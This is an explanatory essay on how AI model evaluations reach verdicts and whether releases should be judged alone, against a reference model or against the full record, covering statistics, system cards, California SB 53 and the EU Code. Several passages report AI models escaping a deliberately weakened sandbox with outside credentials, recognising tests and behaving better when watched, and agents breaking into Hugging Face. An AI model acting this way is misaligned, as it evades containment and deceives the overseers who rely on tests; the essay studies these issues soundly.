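# Whether AI evaluations should be judged one release at a time or against the full record

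## How AI models are tested and how verdicts are reached

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run large sets of these tests before each release. A release is any model version that a developer makes available to users, including updates and variants of earlier models. The developer or an outside tester uses the results to reach a verdict, which is a stated conclusion about the model, for example that it is not capable enough to give dangerous help with biology.

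Developers release new AI models in quick succession. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two more models on 9 November. Each time, there were new tests and verdicts. Anyone testing a new model therefore has plenty of earlier evidence from its predecessors, other developers' models and independent studies. The record is all the results that bear on a question, published or not. People disagree about how much of it a verdict should rest on.

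### One release, from test to verdict

Many large developers set capability thresholds before they test a model. Their published safety policies describe, usually in words, the levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve such policies. Nine set capability thresholds, nine specify when or how often testing takes place, and nine give conditions under which the developer would halt a deployment. Only seven include an intention to test the model at its full ability. For example, a model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Anthropic has two thresholds in this field. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.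 It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, shows the remaining steps. Anthropic chose several kinds of tests for biology and chemistry: experts and non-experts probed the model for help with weapons scenarios, teams of biologists used it in a planning exercise, and automated tests covered tasks relevant to each threshold. Such choices depend partly on cost and usefulness. Anthropic may skip studies with human participants for a model that does not advance the frontier, and it no longer runs its older automated tests of AI research skill because recent models have passed the highest human scores on many of them. The British government's AI Security Institute tests in tiers, as it explains in *Early lessons from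 evaluating frontier AI systems*. It starts with automated tests that take a few days, moves to one or two weeks of manual work if the first results look worrying, and then to several weeks of expert probing and perhaps a study with human participants.

A model can often do more than its first attempt shows. Elicitation means trying to bring out its full ability through prompting, tools, computing time and fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of tasks). Where refusals would have lowered the scores, Anthropic tested an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot of Mythos 5.1, a version without the training that makes a model decline harmful requests. In one CB-2 test, the model received measurements for a set of RNA sequences, predicted the scores of others, and designed new sequences that should score even higher. It had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and up to one million tokens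 (fragments of text), and Anthropic sampled eight attempts. A second variant allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, and supplied eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Elicitation has no natural stopping point. The AI Security Institute wrote, in that early account of its methods, that it had a long way to go before it could claim to reach the ceiling of what a motivated user might achieve.

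A model's score also depends on the harness, the software and settings through which it takes a test. When Anthropic updated the harness for a set of virology questions with images, Claude Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Claude Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful, which seems fair, but a reader who saw only the old results would rank the two models differently from one who saw only the new results.

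Testers then score the answers. A program can check answers to questions that have a single right answer. For open-ended work, testers rely on human experts or on a second AI model that grades against a rubric. The British institute calibrates its automatic graders against experts' scores. Such graders can make simple mistakes. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, gives the example of an AI judge that passes a response because it includes a warning, even though harmful information follows. Anthropic sets a level for each automated biology test that it treats as notable.

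| Automated test | Level that Anthropic treats as notable | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the acquisition of a pathogen (two tasks) | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Average of human experts, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA fragments that evade screening | All five criteria met for all ten pathogens | All five met for one pathogen |
| Designing RNA sequences and predicting their function | Above the 75th percentile of human participants | Exceeded |
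| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Above a specialised protein model | Exceeded |

Mythos 5.1 passed the notable level on four of the five automated tests, including both that relate to CB-2. Anthropic still concluded that the model does not cross CB-2. It treats the automated tests as necessary but insufficient, and gave great weight to the judgment of people who had worked with the model. Expert reviewers rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and nobody gave it 4. The reviewers found that it rarely produced novel ideas, accepted weak questions as the user framed them, sometimes misreported the findings of published work, and wrote laboratory plans that ignored stated constraints. Anthropic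 considered these weaknesses disqualifying. It is somewhat uncertain about the verdict, partly because the reviewers used the helpful-only version, in which the weaknesses may be more pronounced than in the released model.

Numbers inform a verdict of this sort, but people still have to make a judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees with Anthropic's CB-2 verdict on the successor model but complains that nobody has said what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

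The developer then publishes a system card, which reports its tests of the release. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic also publishes risk reports on a separate schedule. These each cover all its models, and each system card explains how the new model changes the latest risk report.

A model that crosses a threshold can still be released if its safeguards match the risk. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards. OpenAI treated all three models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as High in both cybersecurity and biology, and released them. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available with filters that block high-risk biology and cybersecurity requests, and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted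 users. It also applied wider biology safeguards than it uses for weaker models, even though it judged that the model fell below CB-2.

### Kinds of test

The RNA task is a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do when the tester tries to get the most out of it. A safety evaluation measures how a model tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. OpenAI, for instance, gives its models difficult conversations drawn from real use and measures how often their replies stay within its content policies. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.708 on gory content, compared with 0.800 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI switched off its outer layer of filters for that test to measure the model's own behaviour.

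Weak elicitation makes a capability test understate what a model can do. A safety test can make a model look safer than it is if the model recognises the test and behaves better, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. This problem bears on a result reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment) and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than its recent Claude predecessors that it suspected it was being evaluated, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

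Tests also differ in method. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, like the virology questions above. It is cheap to repeat, and its strength as evidence depends on how common the thing it looks for is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for a benchmark on which a model gives no harmful answer at all. Let $p_u$ be the rate of harmful answers in an unacceptably risky model and $p_s$ the rate in an acceptable one. A clean result on $n$ independent prompts multiplies the odds that the model is the risky one by

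$$\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

One well-known public benchmark has 520 prompts. With a test of that size, if the two rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the factor is about 0.07, and a clean result is strong evidence of safety. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the factor is 0.77, and a clean result should hardly change anyone's mind.

In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model more freely. They may follow a set scenario, or start from a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. The biologists and chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 did this. Red-teaming gives a detailed picture of a few situations, though testers usually try each scenario only once, according to the AI Security Institute.

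An uplift study compares people who have an AI model's help with people who do not. For example, one group of novices might plan a harmless laboratory procedure with internet search alone while another group also has the model. The difference in their success is the uplift, which cannot be measured without a group that lacks the model. In Anthropic's planning exercise for Mythos 5.1, five teams designed a defence against an engineered crop disease, and all of them had the model. Anthropic could compare specialists with generalists, but it had to rely on the participants' opinions to judge what the model added. Seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without it.

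### Who tests, and what they can see

Developers do most of the testing and have the most access, including to training snapshots, helpful-only versions, and records of how their own staff use the model. They also decide what to publish. Anthropic withheld many of its internal measures of research speed from the public version of its August 2026 risk report because it considers them sensitive.

Developers bring in specialist organisations for particular tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, worked on the virology tests for Mythos 5.1, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA designs. Anthropic gives outside evaluators versions of a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Much of the evaluators' work is published as a few pages in the developer's own system card, and their access terms determine what else they may publish.

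Government institutes can add knowledge of national security threats that private testers lack. The AI Security Institute tests models before and after release, but does not regard its results as certifying that a model is safe, because it considers the science too young. Academics and other independent researchers mostly work with released models and public test sets. They can usually publish what they like, but they rarely get to use a helpful-only version or see the training process.

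These groups do not always agree about the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts biology tests by the threshold they serve, with a separate category for tests included only for information. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's own tests found little change in biology since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found gains on some tasks and losses on others. So even judging a single release requires some way to weigh conflicting results.

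### Adding up evidence

Other fields, especially medicine, have methods for this. A systematic review gathers all the studies that bear on a question, using search and selection rules set out in advance, and assesses the quality of each. It may include a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of several studies of the same question into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. For AI releases, a cumulative review means using a stated method to reach a verdict from the whole record and revising that verdict as results arrive.

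The word "cumulative" can cover two separate questions, one of which is whether evidence from several tests adds up. Kaur measures how much evidence a single test provides and treats combining sources as a separate problem. Under Kaur's formula, though, ten clean results with a factor of 0.77 each would multiply to about 0.07, so ten tests that each provide almost no evidence would together provide strong evidence. That holds only if the tests are independent and concern the same underlying rate, which is doubtful when they come from ten different models.

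Whether risks add up is a separate question from the dispute over cumulative review, which is about evidence. If ten models each carried an independent 1% chance of contributing to a serious attack, the chance that at least one of them would contribute would be nearly 10%, regardless of the quality of the evidence about each one. A regulator might care a great deal about that total and still want each model judged on its own tests.

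There are three main positions on how to judge a release. Some would judge it on its own tests alone, because only those tests examine the model that people will use. Others would compare it with a model that testers have already assessed and ask whether the two differ in any way that matters. Still others would reach every verdict by cumulative review, which would include results from other developers and independent studies. Actual verdicts can combine these approaches. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a full set of new tests, but its argument about CB-2 relies on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. The new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept the older model below the threshold.

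The first disagreement is over whether results from different models, testers and years can be combined at all. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, so readers generally should not compare scores from its older system cards directly with the latest ones. There is also disagreement over unpublished results, which may make the published record misleading, and over duplicated or badly designed tests, which can make that record look larger and more reliable than it is.

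A disagreement from November 2026 shows how the two approaches can treat the same evidence differently. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for automated research. Its recent verdicts on that threshold have relied partly on seeing no sustained, AI-driven doubling in the pace of its own AI progress. According to thezvi, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had estimated a few days earlier that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Thezvi thinks this estimate rules out a confident verdict, but it referred to a different internal model, reasonably close in capability to Mythos 5.2. Someone who judges each release alone can set the estimate aside for that reason, while someone who judges against the full record would have to include it and decide how much the difference between the two models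 should count.

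## The view that each release should be judged on its own tests

People who hold this view think a verdict should describe the model people are about to use, and that only tests of that model can support it. Earlier results may help testers decide where to look, but they should not count for or against the new model. On this view, METR's estimate of research speed inside Anthropic would be a good reason to test Mythos 5.2 harder, but it would not be evidence about the model itself.

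### The case for a fresh verdict

Running one model a hundred more times gives testers a more precise estimate of that model's success rate, but a new model has its own rate, and its developer has usually trained it to do more than the last one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that developers do not build particular abilities into a model, but shape it through training and find out afterwards what it can do, and sometimes not even then. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called predicting a model's abilities before training "a fun guessing game".

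An assessor who wanted to forecast a new model's dangerous abilities from an old model's results would need to know which lesser abilities always appear first, and how much more training separates them from the dangerous ones. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart found no reliable method for establishing either. Forecasters now have many more models to extrapolate from, but a trend in average ability does not show whether a particular model has a particular dangerous ability.

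A model's behaviour can also change between generations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a Japanese summary of that post, OpenAI warns that the evidence for trusting one generation may not be enough to trust a more capable one. More capable models more often notice that a test's data or surroundings look unnatural. A newer model might therefore match the score an older model earned through good behaviour only because it recognised the test.

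Tests also become less informative as models improve. Once recent models have passed the highest human score on a test, as they have on many of Anthropic's older tests of research skill, an assessor can learn little from another top score about how much more the new model can do.

Negative results can go out of date even when the model stays the same. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the model and on how testers elicited the behaviour, what they counted as harmful, which threat they had in mind and how they drew their samples. Suppose a model fails a hacking task in the spring, when testers give it one prompt and no tools, but succeeds in the autumn, when other testers give it tools and a day of computing time. The spring result was accurate for the spring procedure, but it is no longer evidence that the model cannot do the task, let alone that its successor cannot.

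Further testing of one model changed a verdict in 2026. OpenAI first thought GPT-6 Astra might reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company then gathered more evidence, ran additional evaluations, and concluded that Astra does meet the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction.

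Earlier verdicts might also anchor assessors, which means that the first judgement they see pulls their own towards it. An expert who knows that colleagues rated the last model 2 out of 4 may hesitate to give the next one a 4. How much this affects AI assessments is unclear, but Kaur's mathematics shows how much a favourable history could matter even to a perfectly rational assessor. Let $L$ be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let $O_0$ be the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. A clean result justifies release only if it multiplies those odds by

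$$\tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

or less. If an unsafe release would be 100 times as costly as a delay, and the assessor starts from even odds, $\tau$ is 0.01. Kaur calculates that a clean result then needs 915 independent prompts to separate a harm rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 200. If the assessor instead starts from odds of 1 to 10, because earlier releases passed, $\tau$ rises to 0.1 and 458 prompts are enough. The favourable history has halved the amount of testing. That is sensible if the earlier releases really do resemble the new one, and a mistake if they don't.

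The anchoring argument is weaker than it first appears, though, because assessors could score the new tests before they look at any earlier verdict. They could also follow Kaur's advice to fix the harm categories, the rates they want to detect and the decision criteria in advance.

The last argument is practical. Each release has a date, and someone has to answer for it. At OpenAI, leadership approves or rejects the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. They can order more tests of their own model and question the staff who run them, but they have no such power over a rival's tests. OpenAI complains that it has to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. New studies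 also keep arriving, so an assessor who waits for a complete record will never decide. A deadline is a reason to stop collecting evidence on a certain day, but not to ignore evidence the assessor already has.

### Showing that a model can and showing that it cannot

Defenders of this view can also argue that one sound demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something, whatever earlier tests found. Failed tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, because testers can never try every way of eliciting it. If nine teams fail to get a model to complete an attack and a tenth succeeds, the model can complete the attack, and averaging the ten results would hide this.

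The demonstration does have to be sound, so testers need to check that the answer is correct, that no person supplied the crucial step, and that the solution was not in the test materials. Kaur calculates that if a procedure produces a false success with probability $\varepsilon$, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by $1/\varepsilon$, which is 20 when the chance of a false success is 5%. When successes are very rare, a failure barely changes the odds, because even a capable model would probably have failed.

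A claim that a model cannot do something rests on many failed attempts and on several assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart set out three that matter for an existing model:

- The testers have thought of all the ways in which it could cause serious harm.
- Their harmless substitute tasks are good ones, so that a model which fails the substitute would also fail the real task.
- They have brought out the model's full ability.

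The third assumption is easier to defend when the worry is misuse by people. Testers can use a helpful-only version and fine-tune it, while an attacker has only the guarded public version, so the testers' failure is evidence that an attacker would fail too. If the worry is that the model might cause harm by acting on its own, testers have no such advantage and must get close to the true limit of its ability. Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone can currently justify claiming to have done so. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend these assumptions, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate.

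This supports the release-only view in one respect, because a favourable record consists mostly of earlier models' failures at dangerous tasks, and those are poor evidence about a new and stronger model. But by the same logic, if an outside group has shown that a model can do something dangerous, later clean tests on that model do not cancel the finding. An older model's success does not prove that its successor can do the same task, but if the generally stronger successor fails at it, the testers should suspect their elicitation before they believe the result. An assessor who had set the older result aside would miss this warning.

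The asymmetry also applies only to whether a model can do something. Safety evaluations are often about how frequently a model does something, and a clean result can then be more informative than a failure. On Kaur's benchmark of 520 prompts, a clean result was strong evidence of safety when the riskier model's harm rate was 1 in 100 and the safer model's was 1 in 200. At those rates, a single harmful answer also favours the safer model, because the riskier one should have given about five. It multiplies the odds of the riskier model by about 0.15. At rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, one harmful answer multiplies those odds by 1.54 and a clean result multiplies them by 0.77, so a single failure is stronger evidence for the riskier model than a clean result is against it.

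### Release-based reviews and laws

OpenAI's current procedure follows much of this reasoning, although it begins well before release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in sandboxes. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, it becomes available to people and organisations more broadly. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model needs a safety review to advance to the next.

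The reviewers ask whether the combined protections are enough for that model's capabilities and access. During research, OpenAI is less certain that a model will behave well, so it relies heavily on containment and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models attack the containment. The risks change once employees start using the model. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the policy, staff can then give the model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then watches for attempts to get round security limits or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. A test from the research stage can hardly settle how the model will behave with that access, so even a verdict on one model may need several rounds of evidence.

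OpenAI has also proposed checks that are not tied to releases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The paper says such documentation is harder to make rigorous than in aviation or nuclear power, partly because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". InfoCom reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that companies should prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. Both proposals would still require fresh evidence for a new system, but at an earlier stage.

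*California SB 53* (2025) attaches legal duties to releases. It covers developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Every developer covered must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card.

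The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The required report includes neither comparisons with earlier models nor results from other developers. Developers need not count information that the public can already get in similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model, the broad class of AI model that includes frontier models. A developer therefore cannot exclude information on the ground that its previous model already gave the same help.

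SB 53 lets the largest developers decide when a modification is substantial, though they must describe in their safety frameworks how they do so. In principle, a developer could issue a series of updates, each too small to require a report, and end up with a model quite unlike the one it assessed. Some of the law's other duties depend on a schedule or an event instead. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, and frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves more room for comparison, since a developer can sometimes rely on a reference model that has already been assessed.

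OpenAI does not hold the strict release-only view either. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, risk assessments draw on model evaluations, outside research, literature reviews, monitoring after release and insights from other deployed models. Its rules for the research stage came partly from experience with earlier models. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone and applied that lesson to later models.

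### Two calculations

Suppose testers give a model 20 independent attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of 20 failures is $(1-p)^{20}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14.$$

The clean result is therefore compatible with a success rate of about 14%. The rule of three, a common shortcut, divides 3 by the number of attempts and gives 15%. Someone who can keep trying would not be deterred by a 14% success rate, because ten attempts would produce at least one success nearly 80% of the time.

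When a model fails every attempt, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is higher if there were fewer attempts. Anthropic sampled eight attempts in its RNA test. Eight failures on a pass-or-fail task would leave a bound of 31%. Testers need 299 attempts without a success to lower the bound to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which they often are not. Many test sets contain families of similar prompts, and a model that fails on one member of a family will tend to fail on the others. Kaur uses a standard correction, under which $n$ attempts in families of $m$, with correlation $\rho$ inside each family, carry roughly as much information as

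$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With two families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, 20 attempts are worth about 10 or 11. An expert who sends a hundred messages and adapts each to the last reply has run one trial by Kaur's count, not a hundred.

Defenders of this view are right to object to filling the gap with old results. If the previous model also failed 20 times, combining the two sets gives 40 failures and lowers the bound to about 7%. But this assumes that the new model is no better at the task than the old one, and the new test was run to check whether that is true.

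The second calculation is less comfortable for them, because it looks at a series of verdicts. Suppose that each assessment has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous capability, a figure chosen only for illustration. Over ten releases that all have such a capability, the chance of at least one miss is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

This assumes that the errors are independent, but assessments can share errors if testers keep using the same harness, substitute tasks or weak elicitation. In the extreme case, one blind spot affects all ten assessments or none. The table also includes a mixed case, with a 5% chance of a blind spot that affects all ten and enough independent error to keep each assessment's overall miss rate at 10%.

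| How the errors arise | At least one of ten missed | All ten missed | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 65% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 |
| Partly from a shared blind spot | 45% | About 5% | 1 |
| Entirely from a shared blind spot | 10% | 10% | 1 |

Sharing does not change the average number of missed capabilities, but it makes missing at least one less likely and missing all of them much more likely.

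The value of earlier evidence depends on whether testing errors are independent. At one extreme, they are, and a miss is likely to come to light soon because the next assessment has a 90% chance of finding the capability in the next model. Testers should then re-examine the model they had passed, which people may still be using, but a strict release-by-release rule gives them no reason to do so. At the other extreme, the errors come from a shared blind spot and the earlier results repeat the same mistake ten times. Reading those results together would make an assessor more confident without adding any information.

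### Better tests instead of older ones

Defenders reply that the remedy for both problems is a better test. Cutting the miss rate from 10% to 1% reduces the chance of at least one miss in ten dangerous releases from 65% to just under 10% if errors are independent, and from 10% to 1% if the blind spot is fully shared. No number of old results from the faulty test could achieve the second reduction.

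Kaur's analysis supports this view. It holds that the strength of a test's evidence depends on how much its results differ between unsafe and safe models, and illustrates this with invented rates. In one example, a red-teaming campaign would produce harmful output from 90% of unacceptably risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is risky fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to lower the odds as much, if the harm rates being compared were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. A second campaign also succeeds against 90% of risky models, but it succeeds against 85% of acceptable ones too, so five clean runs of it provide less evidence than one clean run of the first.

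Better tests do not by themselves solve the problem with older releases, because someone still has to run them on models that passed a weaker test. A developer could commit to doing this routinely. OpenAI can at least re-evaluate existing safety assessments if new data comes to light, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

A verdict based on one release's own tests still depends on earlier evidence about how good those tests are. To know that a procedure catches 90% of risky models, testers have to try it on a model known to have the dangerous capability, which Kaur calls a positive control. They also need to know roughly how often it gives a false alarm on an acceptable model. Both figures must come from other models, because testers do not yet know whether the new release is risky. Even then, a model that recognises the test may behave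 differently from the control, which would make the procedure look better than it is. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such controls but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them, and without that figure nobody can judge how strong the evidence from a clean result is.

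## The view that a release should be compared with an earlier model

Testers can also compare a new release with an older model that is well understood. If the release does not differ from the older model in any way that could raise the risk, the conclusion about the older model applies to it too. If it does, the release needs a full assessment of its own. Anthropic relied partly on this kind of comparison to argue that Claude Opus 5.5 falls below CB-2.

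### The case for comparison

Many releases change little from the previous model. A developer may issue several versions of one model that differ only in their fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, and testing each one from scratch would mostly repeat earlier work.

Full assessments are also slow. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most tests of severe risks. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only three weeks after Fable 5.1. Teams can test two models at once, but rushing can make the tests worse. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required a round of evaluations every three months. In a history of that policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best.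 It then lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. If that was the right decision, a few thorough assessments with quick comparisons in between may produce better evidence than a hurried full assessment of every release.

There is a statistical argument too. Suppose a test gives model $i$ the score

$$y_i = \theta_i + b + e_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's true ability, $b$ is an error the test makes about every model, and $e_i$ is random error. The difference between two models is then

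$$y_2 - y_1 = (\theta_2 - \theta_1) + (e_2 - e_1).$$

The shared error has gone. If poor tools cost every model 10 points, both scores are wrong but the gap between them is right.

The difference between the two models' scores contains the random errors in both, which do not cancel. If each score has a standard error of 3 points and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 4.2 points. Testers can reduce this standard error by giving both models the same questions, because a question that is unusually hard for one will often be hard for the other. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the difference falls to about 2.3 points, less than that of either score.

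Comparing a release with an earlier model assumes that the error is the same for both. This assumption can fail, as when an updated harness reversed the ranking of Mythos 5 and Opus 5 on Anthropic's virology questions. Evaluation awareness is a worse problem, because the error grows with each generation if newer models recognise tests more often.

An error shared by both evaluations cancels out when the models are compared, but it remains in the verdict on the earlier model. If weak elicitation hid a dangerous ability in that model, a successor with the same ability will look no different and will receive the same wrong verdict. The comparison can therefore be no more reliable than the assessment of the earlier model. Anthropic's uncertainty about its verdict on Mythos 5.1 also applies to any argument about Opus 5.5 that relies on the two models being similar.

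### Appendix 2 of the EU Code

The European Union has detailed rules for such comparisons in the Code of Practice that the European Commission released on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

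Before putting such a model on the market, a developer that has signed the Code must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. A systemic risk is, roughly, one that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could do serious damage across the EU. Developers must always consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

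Appendix 2 offers a shorter route for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". The route applies to one risk at a time, so a release might qualify for it on manipulation and still need full treatment for cyberattacks. The comparison is between individual model versions, not whole families.

A safe reference model must meet three requirements. It must either have completed the full assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out. The developer must know enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies, access to tools and safeguards. There must be no other reasonable grounds for thinking the risk is unacceptable.

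The exception for older models allows a model to be used as a reference even if no one has assessed it under the Code. But the exception mostly helps developers of smaller models, because a frontier model released in late 2026 will rarely score as low as one from before July 2025.

The new release then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. After identifying the risks afresh, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
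2. The new model's scores on relevant, up-to-date and lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds for expecting an increase.

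The second condition would be unworkable without a margin of error. Suppose a developer tests two copies of the same model on ten benchmarks. If there are no ties and the errors are independent, each copy has an even chance of scoring higher on any one benchmark, so the chance that the second copy never outscores the first is only about 1 in 1,000. A margin of error prevents this false alarm, but it also means real gains can go undetected. If both models score 60% on a 500-question benchmark, the new one could still be about 5 points better (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval with independent errors).

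Samwald and colleagues therefore also require "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement error and any lack of information about the reference model. Appendix 2 does not give a figure for this margin. A cautious developer would accept a release as similarly safe only if the largest plausible gain was too small to matter. In the example, the developer could ask 2,000 questions instead of 500, which would halve the uncertainty to about 2.5 points, or require the new model to score several points below the reference.

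A release that qualifies does not need testing by independent external evaluators for that risk. For other releases, the developer must arrange such testing unless it searched early and found no qualified evaluators. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer of a qualifying model also does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report. These exemptions save considerable work, but the developer makes the comparison itself, at least initially. If it finds that its new model is similar to the old one, that finding removes the requirement for external testing that might have shown otherwise.

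A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if an outside study finds a dangerous ability that its developer missed. The developer then has six months either to find another reference similar to the newer model, or to treat the newer model as subject to the whole chapter and complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The Code therefore requires more work on every model whose assessment relied on the old reference, which a strict release-by-release rule would not. But six months is a long time. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 only ten weeks after releasing Fable 5.1, and Appendix 2 does not require a developer to withdraw the dependent model while it looks for a new reference.

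### Drift through small steps

The main objection to comparison is that small differences add up. Suppose an assessor lets each release score up to 2 points higher than its immediate predecessor on a test of dangerous ability. If the first model scores 40, the next ten can score 42, 44, 46 and so on up to 60. The last is 20 points above the model that testers originally judged safe, and no release has failed. In general, if the permitted step is $\delta$, the rule

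$$s_k \le s_{k-1} + \delta$$

only guarantees that the $n$-th release scores no more than $s_0 + n\delta$.

A fixed reference prevents this. The rule becomes

$$s_k \le s_0 + \delta,$$

and the second release, at 44, already fails because it is 4 points above the original. Its developer must then carry out a full assessment. If the model passes, it can become the new reference. The reference may still move, but only when somebody has tested whether the model at the new level is acceptable.

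A fixed reference model also makes drift easier to detect. With the standard error of 4.2 points from the earlier example, testers could not reliably distinguish a 2-point step from chance, but they could detect a 20-point gap, which is nearly five standard errors wide. However, somebody has to keep the old model available and run it again whenever the harness changes. The test must also be hard enough that the newer model doesn't score near the maximum, because two models with nearly perfect scores will look alike even if one is far more capable.

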